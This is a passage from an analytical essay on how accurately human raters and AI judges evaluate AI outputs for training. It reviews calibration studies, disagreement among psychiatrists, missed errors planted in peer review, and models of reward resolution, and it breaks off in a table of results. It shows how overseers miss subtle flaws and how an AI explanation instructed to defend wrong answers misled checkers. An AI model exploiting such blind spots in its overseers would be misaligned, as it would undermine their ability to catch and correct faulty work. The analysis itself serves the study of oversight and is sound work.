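Overconfidence also depends on the difficulty of the task. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants got 53% right, hardly better than guessing, but were 68% confident on average. When people had to say from a chart whether a stock had gone up or down, they got 47% right and were 65% confident. The gap was smaller on easier questions, and people who got more than about 80% right tended to be underconfident. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, is a problem for oversight because it suggests that as outputs become harder to judge, evaluators' confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy.

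Feedback improves calibration, and it can do so quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later trained people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, giving them a detailed report on their calibration after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first report. The improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others, so a rater who learns to be calibrated on trivia questions may be no better calibrated on code.

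### Why a wrong judgment can feel right

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and good feedback. When these conditions fail, they explain, confidence is a poor guide because an intuition usually arrives as a single answer, and people cannot tell from how it feels whether it came from long practice or a crude shortcut.

One of their examples is Julie, a graduating senior who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is a weak predictor of college grades, so the best guess is much closer to average. People have answered an easier question without noticing. A code reviewer can do the same if she means to judge whether a patch handles payments safely but instead judges whether it looks professional.

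Confidence also depends on how well the evidence fits together, often more than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence makes people too sure. For example, the payment patch might come with a comment that retries are safe, a function name that implies the same, and a summary that repeats the comment. Because the same model wrote all three, together they are hardly better evidence than one alone.

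Real experts sometimes notice when a problem is beyond their expertise. Klein emphasizes physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and start deliberately searching for the diagnosis. Weather forecasters and structural engineers often know which colleague would understand a problem better. Kahneman was more interested in professionals who carry their confidence from work they are good at into work they are not. Klein's experts also need to see something odd before they become suspicious, and the faulty patch looks normal.

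### How much of the overconfidence is real?

Some psychologists argue that experiments exaggerate overconfidence, partly because of how the questions are chosen. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting compared typical quiz questions with questions about which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger. People got about 53% of the quiz questions right and were 67% confident. On the city questions, they got about 72% right and were 71% confident. The cues people use to guess may work well in general but fail on questions chosen for being surprising.

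Another objection is that random error in how people report their confidence can make them look miscalibrated. Imagine a grader who feels 70% sure of every verdict and is right 70% of the time, but who writes down 50%, 70% or 90% more or less at random. She is right 70% of the time whatever she writes, so she looks overconfident when she writes 90% and underconfident when she writes 50%, though on average she has no bias. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that such random error can produce both patterns in the same data. Random error could similarly explain some of the hard-easy effect, since a set of questions can look hard partly because people had bad luck on it.

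These objections probably don't explain all of the overconfidence. When Joshua Klayman and colleagues allowed for them in 1999, they still found a little overconfidence on two-choice questions and a lot when people estimated a number by giving a range. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, though some of that gap may come from the choice of questions and from random error.

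Labels marked with 90% confidence that are right 70% of the time harm a model's training equally, whatever the cause of the overconfidence. The objection about question choice may also be less reassuring here than in psychology, because the errors that survive training are the ones raters tend to miss, much like trick questions in which the usual cues are misleading.

### People judging AI outputs

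*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The 86 participants judged AI-written assertions for short Python functions. An assertion is a line of code that should raise an error if the function's result is wrong. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 in every case.

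For one function, which lists the numbers that two lists share, only 10% of participants noticed that the assertion was wrong because it failed when a number appeared twice in the first list. Explanatory comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Accuracy was lower with these comments (54% against 63%), though that difference may be due to chance. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

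Help from AI can have the same effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI answers about science articles, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. People who saw an AI-written explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% of people who had the full article, and they caught fewer of the errors. Both groups were about equally confident, at between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. The researchers said that a different AI would check each answer, but they had told that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. Participants were less confident about answers that combined information from across an article, and they judged those answers less accurately. They could apparently sense that a question was hard, but not that the explanation had misled them.

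In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people making decisions with AI advice were more confident when the advice was correct, but only by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. The relationship can also reverse. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that more confident people gave more complete answers if they had declined AI advice, but less complete answers if they had asked for it.

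The best result for people comes from a test with photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 untrained people a mix of real photographs and AI-made imitations, like those someone might submit in a dispute over damaged goods. Accuracy rose from about 30% at the second-lowest of seven confidence ratings to 82% at the highest, so the ratings gave some indication of which judgments were right. But they were too high overall. If the highest rating means certainty and the lowest means a guess, as the researchers assumed, people were on average about 85% sure but right only 65% of the time.

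### Whether AI judges are calibrated

Four AI models took the same photograph test, and their confidence ratings were less useful. Almost all the ratings were at the top of the scale, and the models were right less often when they gave the highest rating than when they gave lower ones. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 and 29% of the time when it rated it 7. Three of the models never answered "unsure", and GPT-5.1 did so for only 9 of 1,400 images.

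But the test made the models look worse than they were. They never labeled a real photograph fake, so all their errors were fakes labeled real. Their test set included six fakes for every real photograph, while people were shown equal numbers. GPT-5.1 was right on 42% of the images it judged but would have scored 66% on an even mix. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence into a single score for how fake an image looked, three of the four models ranked fakes above real photographs more reliably than people did. So the models had picked up useful information that their stated confidence did not convey.

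When the outputs are text, calibration varies widely between models. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The strongest judges were right about 77% of the time, and their confidence was off by about 12 percentage points on average. GPT-4o was right half the time, and its confidence was off by 39 points. Ten of the 14 models had a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than they would have scored by giving a probability of 50% every time.

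Researchers can measure an AI judge's confidence by asking it for a number, by repeating the same question and counting how often the answer stays the same, or by reading the probability the model gives to the word that states its verdict. In the study by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4o looked slightly worse under the last two methods than under the first. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that every AI judge it tested changed a substantial share of its verdicts when researchers asked again or challenged it.

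The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones can still have the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to guess authors' ages. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to 88% that it was much like Grader A, except that a constant confidence is calibrated only if it matches the model's accuracy. The task is unusual and its cues are weak, so it may show the models at their worst.

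Models also seem to trust their own work too much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four answers, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answers came from a user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

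### What abstaining can repair

An evaluator who abstains declines to judge an output and either leaves it to someone else or leaves it out of the training data. How much this helps depends on resolution. If Grader B accepts the 60 outputs she rates at 90% and rejects the other 40, she is right about 78 of the 100. If she instead sends those 40 to a specialist who makes no mistakes, the two of them are right about 94. Grader A has no reason to send one output rather than another. If she sends the specialist 40 at random and accepts the rest, they are right about 82 on average.

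*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap AI judge called JEV, which returns only a verdict and probabilities, and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, JEV had to send 74% to match GPT-6. The method worked less well when the wrong answer was written in a more impressive style. On long prose with no reference text to check against, every AI judge in the study was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance, so confidence gave little basis for choosing which cases to send.

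Disagreement among a panel of judges can signal an unreliable verdict, but the judges can also all be wrong together. To catch such cases, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combined three warning signs into a risk score: a close overall preference, a judge whose confidence doesn't fit what the others' answers predict, and verdicts that shift when researchers change the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. Keeping only the half of verdicts with the fewest warning signs raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points. In one case, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but the method flagged the verdict for review because their preferences changed sharply when the two answers were swapped. Ba and colleagues caution that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share the same biases.

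Developers can also keep every verdict and give the uncertain ones less weight in training. This limits the damage from mistakes the evaluator suspects, but it gives relatively more influence to the six wrong outputs that Grader B rated at 90%, because they keep their full weight while the doubtful verdicts lose some of theirs.

A team can try to raise doubts when nobody has any. In Klein's "premortem," people imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Treating the failure as certain is supposed to help them think of more criticisms. The reviewer could assume that the patch has charged a customer twice and look for how it happened, but she would first have to think of double charges as a possible problem.

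Even when a reviewer is right to abstain, the model goes without useful feedback if the developers have nobody better to ask. If the reviewer abstains on both payment patches, the model no longer gets a reward for the faulty one, but it doesn't learn to prefer the sound one either.

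## How reliable are the people who rate AI outputs?

If one rater declines to judge an output, it may go to another rater who works under the same conditions. Research on other professions suggests that those conditions should include visible signs of quality and prompt feedback on whether each judgment was right. Rating work often lacks at least one of these.

### Who does the rating, and how long they get

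*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual rater as a paid annotator who works for a contractor or through a crowdwork platform. Label quality depends on whom the company hires, how it trains and tests them, what it pays and how it designs the task. For sensitive subjects such as mental health, developers often rely on a few specialists instead.

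Outsiders can rarely check how hard a rater was working when she gave a label. The datasets available to researchers contain the prompt, the outputs and her choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater ID. They usually leave out her workload, her breaks and what she had just read. For example, they usually wouldn't show if a rater choosing between two replies to a grieving person in the afternoon had spent the morning labeling descriptions of violence for a safety filter.

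Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that this kind of strain changes what raters reward, and they have a plan to test this but no data yet. Suppose rested raters prefer a measured reply to a gushing one 60% of the time, while strained raters prefer it 40% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, the measured reply wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the comparisons. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would make the 54% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation, so it may not apply to people who compare ordinary answers.

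The time available to raters varies widely. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took a few seconds over each pair of video clips, while reviewers in one medical-journal trial spent nearly two hours on a paper. Raters need enough time for the task, and even those who know the subject well and have the right answers in front of them can run out of it.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve experienced graders 82 exam answers that an AI model had already marked, along with a sample solution. The graders had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. Most soon realized that they couldn't finish this way. One blamed the layout of the answers for bringing back old grading habits.

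The graders then considered skimming, or checking only the answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be worst. They also considered looking at students on the edge of failing, or at whatever was easiest to check. Nobody had told them which errors mattered most, and some wanted clearer responsibilities.

Their feelings about the students also affected what they looked for. One grader checked answers with full marks because it seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another concentrated on marks that were too harsh, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". This person would do little to correct an AI grader that was too generous, even if its mistakes were easy to see. The study was about designing better software for overseers, so it collected their experiences and didn't measure how many wrong marks they caught.

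### What raters find out afterwards

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of people who did oversight as part of their real jobs. It followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymized conversations and wrote comments on how the assistant had behaved.

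The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant changed only once, in week nine, when the researchers summarized the comments into new instructions. These were mostly to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. For two months before that, the tutors had no sign that their comments had any effect, and one said they "don't know whether it helps".

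The tutors weren't sure what they were aiming for either. One realized that what looked like a problem in one chat looked like the opposite in another. Only one of the eight tutors reported a growing sense of mastery between weeks five and nine, and some reported a weaker one, although people usually feel more capable as they practice. The sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight after the researchers updated the assistant and gave the tutors a better interface, which included feedback on their comments. With eight people and several changes at once, the study can't show which change helped, and feeling more capable doesn't necessarily mean judging better.

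People who rate AI outputs often get feedback in the form of a colleague's comments on their own comments. A tutor who advises an AI assistant can learn from this feedback how her judgment looks to a colleague, but not whether students learned more when the assistant followed her advice. To find that out, she would need something like the students' later exam results.

Journals have tried the same thing with peer reviewers. In some trials, reviewers received a copy of the editor's rating of their review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled these trials with others that tested training and mentoring, and found no clear effect on review quality, although the results varied a lot between trials. Reviewers also often lack a clear goal. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of respondents said there was too little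 guidance on how to review.

Feedback from colleagues can correct a rater who has unusual standards or has misread the instructions. But if she notices a real flaw that everyone else has missed, the feedback will be that she was wrong.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Agreement among raters is a popular measure of reliability because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. But most major papers on RLHF don't report it in their methods, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

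Jafari and colleagues measured how much three certified psychiatrists agreed with each other. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, for 360 answers in total.

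The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practicing on other examples and discussing the scores they disagreed on. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Ratings on a factor vary for several reasons. The answers differ in quality, some raters are more lenient than others, and a particular rater may react unusually to a particular answer. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the answers themselves:

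ICC = V<sub>answers</sub> / (V<sub>answers</sub> + V<sub>raters</sub> + V<sub>rest</sub>)

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. An ICC of 1 would mean the psychiatrists gave identical scores, and an ICC of 0 would mean one psychiatrist's scores were no help in predicting which answers another would score higher. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

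| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

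The lowest figure, an ICC of 0.087, is for boundaries, meaning how clear the answer is about the limits of an AI. Less than a tenth of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from who was doing the scoring. The figure does not mean that the psychiatrists agreed 8.7% of the time.

Averaging the ratings raises the ICC because it divides the last two terms of the formula by the number of raters. With three psychiatrists, the ICC for boundaries rises to 0.223. By the same arithmetic, it would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, assuming the others differed as much as these three did. Another 32 psychiatrists would then produce much the same average, but that average still might not be the right standard for an AI.

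The ICC can be low even when raters differ only slightly. If all 360 answers were about equally good, V<sub>answers</sub> would be close to zero and so would the ICC, even if the psychiatrists never differed by more than a point. This could explain some of the low figures, since modern models may write fairly similar answers to the same kind of message.

It can't explain the scores on boundaries, where the gap was large. The psychiatrist the paper calls Rater A gave an average score of 3.82, while Rater C gave 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203. Alpha is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict, and it can fall below zero when they keep to different parts of the scale, as A and C did.

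Follow-up interviews explained the gap. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few answers did this. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their rule consistently. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again.

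Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view of the answer. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values and that better measurement can't resolve it. That seems a little too strong for boundaries. If the instructions had said whether an AI must identify itself, the scores would probably have converged at once. But they would have converged because the developers had chosen a rule, and a psychiatrist could apply that rule perfectly while disagreeing with it.

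The raters also disagreed more where mistakes could be most dangerous. On the five-point scale, scores deviated by an average of about 0.60 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Clinicians find it hard to agree even when they can meet the patient. In field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement ranged from slight to good depending on the diagnosis. The three raters had only a few paragraphs of text, no history, and no way to learn what the user would do next.

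The exact numbers call for caution, partly because three psychiatrists are enough to show that experts may disagree this much, but too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another a higher score means more harm, so it is unclear whether C's very high harm scores meant that the answers were dangerous or safe. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists based both scores on one overall impression of risk.

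Differences in leniency also lower the ICC, but they matter less when raters compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. If rater A always gave answers one point more than rater C, the two would still make the same choices in a comparison. Low figures like these are therefore most worrying for systems that use the scores directly, such as a filter that blocks every answer rated below 3.

### The same rater on another day

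Some disagreement between people arises because individuals rate the same thing inconsistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this inconsistency in two public datasets. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to an AI in PluriHarms, both on 100-point scales.

Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because the paired items were less alike, and some of the requests differed in how harmful they were. Among the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 17% had scores more than 30 points apart.

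A chatbot answered "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help. One rater scored this same reply on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater had no real opinion. This is understandable, since there is little to like or dislike about a greeting, but a rating form still requires a number. The researchers compare this to a well-known problem in political surveys, where people asked the same question months apart give almost unrelated answers because they never had a view on it.

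Scores like these are mostly noise, so with enough raters they should average out. In a more serious example, a rater gave 100 for harm to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The second request used more technical language, which may have made it sound like ordinary engineering. If technical language has this effect on many raters, the error won't average out.

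Some evidence suggests that inconsistent raters' scores lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

The remaining raters' consistency doesn't show that they were right, since someone who pays no attention and scores every request at 100 is perfectly consistent. Strict raters who stay near the top of the scale have less room to contradict themselves, which could account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way leads to better reward models. They also found that age, politics and other personal characteristics were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent, so developers can't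 solve the problem by hiring raters with different characteristics.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Even a high rate of agreement may mean very little. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of every 100 patches without reading them. They will both approve a given patch about 90.25% of the time and both reject it 0.25% of the time, so they will agree on 90.5% of patches. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

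kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two careless reviewers have a kappa of 0. In the field trials of the DSM-5, kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78.

Agreement between raters, even after correcting for chance, doesn't measure their accuracy. When a question has a right answer and only two options, two raters who disagree can't both be right. If they disagree on 30% of outputs, one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy can be at most 85%. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. If all the reviewers approve the payment patch that charges customers twice, they agree perfectly and are all wrong.

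The upper limit applies only if there is a right answer. When A and C disagreed about disclaimers, neither had made a factual mistake, so there was no error for a better-trained psychiatrist to avoid. Two psychiatrists might score an answer differently because one missed a dangerous piece of advice, or because both noticed it and disagreed about how much risk an AI should take. The scores alone don't show which happened, but interviews can, as they did for boundaries.

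To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need to know the right answers before the rating begins, and one way to do this is to insert mistakes into the outputs on purpose.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), researchers inserted eight errors into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight errors. Some found four or five, but many found none.

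The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reviews. Neither made a clear difference to the number of errors they reported. But reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, though this estimate is imprecise. If the effect is real, knowing the names changed reviewers' verdicts without helping them find more errors.

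Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%.

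The reviewers took their time. Those without training spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper, and those with training spent 117. They were also working in their own field, with a familiar kind of material, and nobody had tried to make the errors persuasive. Some errors were much easier to find than others. More than 60% of reviewers noticed when a trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, about twice the average detection rate.

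The true miss rates may be somewhat lower, because these studies count only the flaws reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early might recommend rejection without listing the rest. Such omissions matter more when training an AI model than when deciding whether to publish a paper, because the model isn't penalized for flaws that go unreported.

These results also show why checking raters against one another can mislead. Suppose that every reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each error, as on the first *BMJ* paper, and that the reviewers work independently. Two of them will agree about a given error 59% of the time, but in 86% of those cases both will have missed it. On a panel of five, a reviewer who catches an error will be outvoted about two times in three, and more often if the error is harder than average to catch. If the majority decides who was right, the reviewers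 who catch the most errors will look unreliable.

Training made only a small difference. Schroter and colleagues compared reviewers who attended a workshop, reviewers who used a self-teaching package and reviewers who got no training. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that the self-taught group improved somewhat, but the gain didn't seem to last. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

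### Checking code and facts

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones, even though people who check AI outputs ought to have an easier job than journal reviewers. They read shorter texts and usually answer a direct question about each one.

This 51% isn't directly comparable with the 70% that the *BMJ* reviewers missed, so it doesn't show that programmers are better at their job. A programmer who flipped a coin would have rejected half of the incorrect assertions, along with half of the correct ones, but a reviewer can't find a particular flaw in a statistical method that way. The programmers' result is poor given that each function was short and the possible mistake was confined to one line.

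The share of answers that raters accept can also look right when their individual judgments are wrong. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 70% of the AI answers about science articles were correct, and people who had the full article accepted 71.5%. Someone who accepted that share of the answers at random would match the 70% just as closely. Measuring the readers' judgment therefore requires both the share of correct answers they accepted (the hit rate) and the share of incorrect answers they accepted (the false-positive rate).

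Whether raters catch errors depends at least as much on how difficult the errors are as on who is checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the overseer can do anything useful about them. A miss rate therefore applies to a particular combination of people, errors and working conditions. If the model improves until it makes only subtle mistakes, the same raters can miss a larger share of them without having become any worse at their work.

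### When the cues disappear

AI-generated images have become harder to tell from photographs. Das, a researcher at Epoch AI, reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which is close to chance.

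This result is about where an image came from, not how good it is. A generated picture may be better than a real photograph, and someone who can't tell which is which might still be an excellent judge of which one better fits a magazine article. If the aim is to generate images that look real, people's failure to spot them is even a sign of success.

The result is still relevant to quality because it shows how quickly useful cues can stop working. Early models often drew hands or lettering wrong, and people learned to look for these mistakes. As the mistakes grew rarer, their absence stopped being evidence that a picture was real. Similarly, a code reviewer who has learned to distrust clumsy AI-written code could miss bugs once a model writes tidy code.

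Detection rates also depend on how complex the scene is, how long people can look at it, and whether someone has picked out the most convincing images. Practice helps if it draws attention to cues that still work. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports on research in which training people to look for the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy.

That is a much larger improvement than journals got from training their reviewers. One likely reason is that the designers of the face training knew which cues worked and could teach them. A flaw in a research paper can be in the choice of patients, the statistics or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, so a short course can't list visible signs for them all. The face training may need frequent updates, though, since faces made by the next model might not show the same signs.

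### Which tasks suit human raters

Rating tasks differ in how well they meet the conditions for skilled judgment. The table lists them from most to least favorable. The order is approximate because the studies behind it measured different things.

| Task | Can the rater see what separates good from bad? | Can the rater find out whether the judgment was right? | What studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
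| Checking exam marks against a sample solution | Usually, given enough time | Yes, if some answers have known marks | Graders with 15 seconds per answer could not check everything |
| Judging one line of a short program | Yes, but the flaw may appear only with unusual inputs | Yes, by running it on those inputs | Programmers accepted 51% of incorrect assertions |
| Reviewing a research paper | Often, but the flaws are scattered and need expert knowledge | Rarely, and usually much later | Reviewers missed about 70–75% of planted errors |
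| Telling whether an image is AI-generated | Less and less as models improve | Yes in a test, seldom in daily life | 54% correct for recent models |
| Rating an AI's mental-health advice | Only partly, because the effect depends on a user the rater never meets | Almost never | ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295 for one psychiatrist |
| Scoring a greeting | There may be nothing to see | There is nothing to find out | One rater gave the same reply 10, 50 and 100 |

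Poor ratings do little harm at the bottom of the table, because a slightly too cheerful chatbot greeting leaves nobody much worse off. Mental-health advice is also near the bottom, but the stakes are much higher.

A task's place in the table can change with the question developers ask. "How good is this mental-health answer?" combines several kinds of question, which the three psychiatrists had to answer together in eight scores. A rater can look up whether the phone number for a crisis line is correct. Developers have to decide whether an AI should always identify itself, and asking more raters to score it from 1 to 5 only hides that decision in an average. No psychiatrist can tell whether the answer will make a particular person safer by reading the text more carefully, because that depends on what happens later.

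Developers could also create some of the missing feedback by mixing outputs that contain planted flaws into ordinary work and immediately telling raters which ones they missed. This would show each rater's false-positive rate and reward someone who catches a flaw that the rest of the panel missed. But it works only for flaws that somebody already knows how to plant. Raters who become good at finding those may be no better at finding flaws that neither they nor the developers have thought of.

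## How does an evaluator's perception set the resolution of the reward?

A rater who misses many errors at random can still supply a useful reward, but even a careful rater supplies no useful information about a kind of error they can't see. The difference is in reward resolution, which is how finely the reward separates outputs that differ in true quality. Murphy also used "resolution" for one part of the Brier score. Simple models of rating show what limits reward resolution and when more labels help.

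### Comparing two outputs

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare things. Each time a rater looks at an output, its perceived quality is its true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of them are within σ of zero. The rater picks whichever output looks better at that moment.

If one output is better by Δ, she picks it with probability

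P(better output chosen) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because she makes an independent error on each output, and the difference between the two errors has a spread of σ√2.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and σ is 10 points. A patch that is better by 10 points wins 76% of the time, and one that is better by 2 points wins 56% of the time. Asking several raters and taking the majority helps, but the number needed rises quickly:

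| True gap in quality | One rater picks the better output | Independent votes for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 92% | 3 |
| σ | 76% | 9 (7 votes give 94%) |
| 0.5σ | 64% | about 33 |
| 0.2σ | 56% | about 210 |
| 0.1σ | 53% | about 850 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

For small gaps, halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. Developers rarely collect 210 votes on one pair of outputs. They usually collect one or a few on each of many pairs, and the reward model pools pairs that differ in the same way. Even with pooling, the reward model needs a couple of hundred comparisons to be fairly sure which side of a 0.2σ difference is better.

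The Bradley–Terry model, which links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, is similar to Thurstone's but replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve of nearly the same shape. If raters prefer one output to another 76% of the time, the two rewards differ by 1.15 points. If they prefer it 56% of the time, the rewards differ by 0.23. The reward therefore measures how reliably raters can tell two outputs apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a patch without a misspelled button label to the same patch with one, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. Suppose another patch has a bug that charges customers twice, but only one rater in ten notices it and the rest choose at random. The version without the bug wins 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. The penalty for the spelling mistake is then about 23 times the penalty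 for charging customers twice.

### Grading pass or fail

When a grader accepts or rejects each output, the average reward depends on the hit rate (TPR, for true-positive rate), the false-positive rate (FPR) and c, the chance that the model's output is correct:

expected reward = FPR + c × (TPR − FPR)

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for graders whose errors are random. Correct outputs earn a point at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, so replacing a wrong output with a correct one adds only TPR − FPR points on average.

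If 80% of the model's patches are sound, the reviewer who accepts 95% of sound patches and 75% of faulty ones gives it an average reward of 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.91. If the model improves until 90% are sound, the average rises to 0.93. With a perfect grader, it would have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. The perfect grader needs to see about 70 patches from each version, and the reviewer about 1,000, for a 95% chance that the better version gets the higher average.

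When correct and wrong outputs pass at the same rate, c drops out of the formula and the model earns the same reward however good its work is. This happens when a reviewer approves everything or flips a coin. If wrong outputs pass more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Rate or Fate?* by training a small model to write Python programs. They ran each program against tests, then flipped some of the results at random before giving them to the model as rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

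| Hit rate | False-positive rate | Gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
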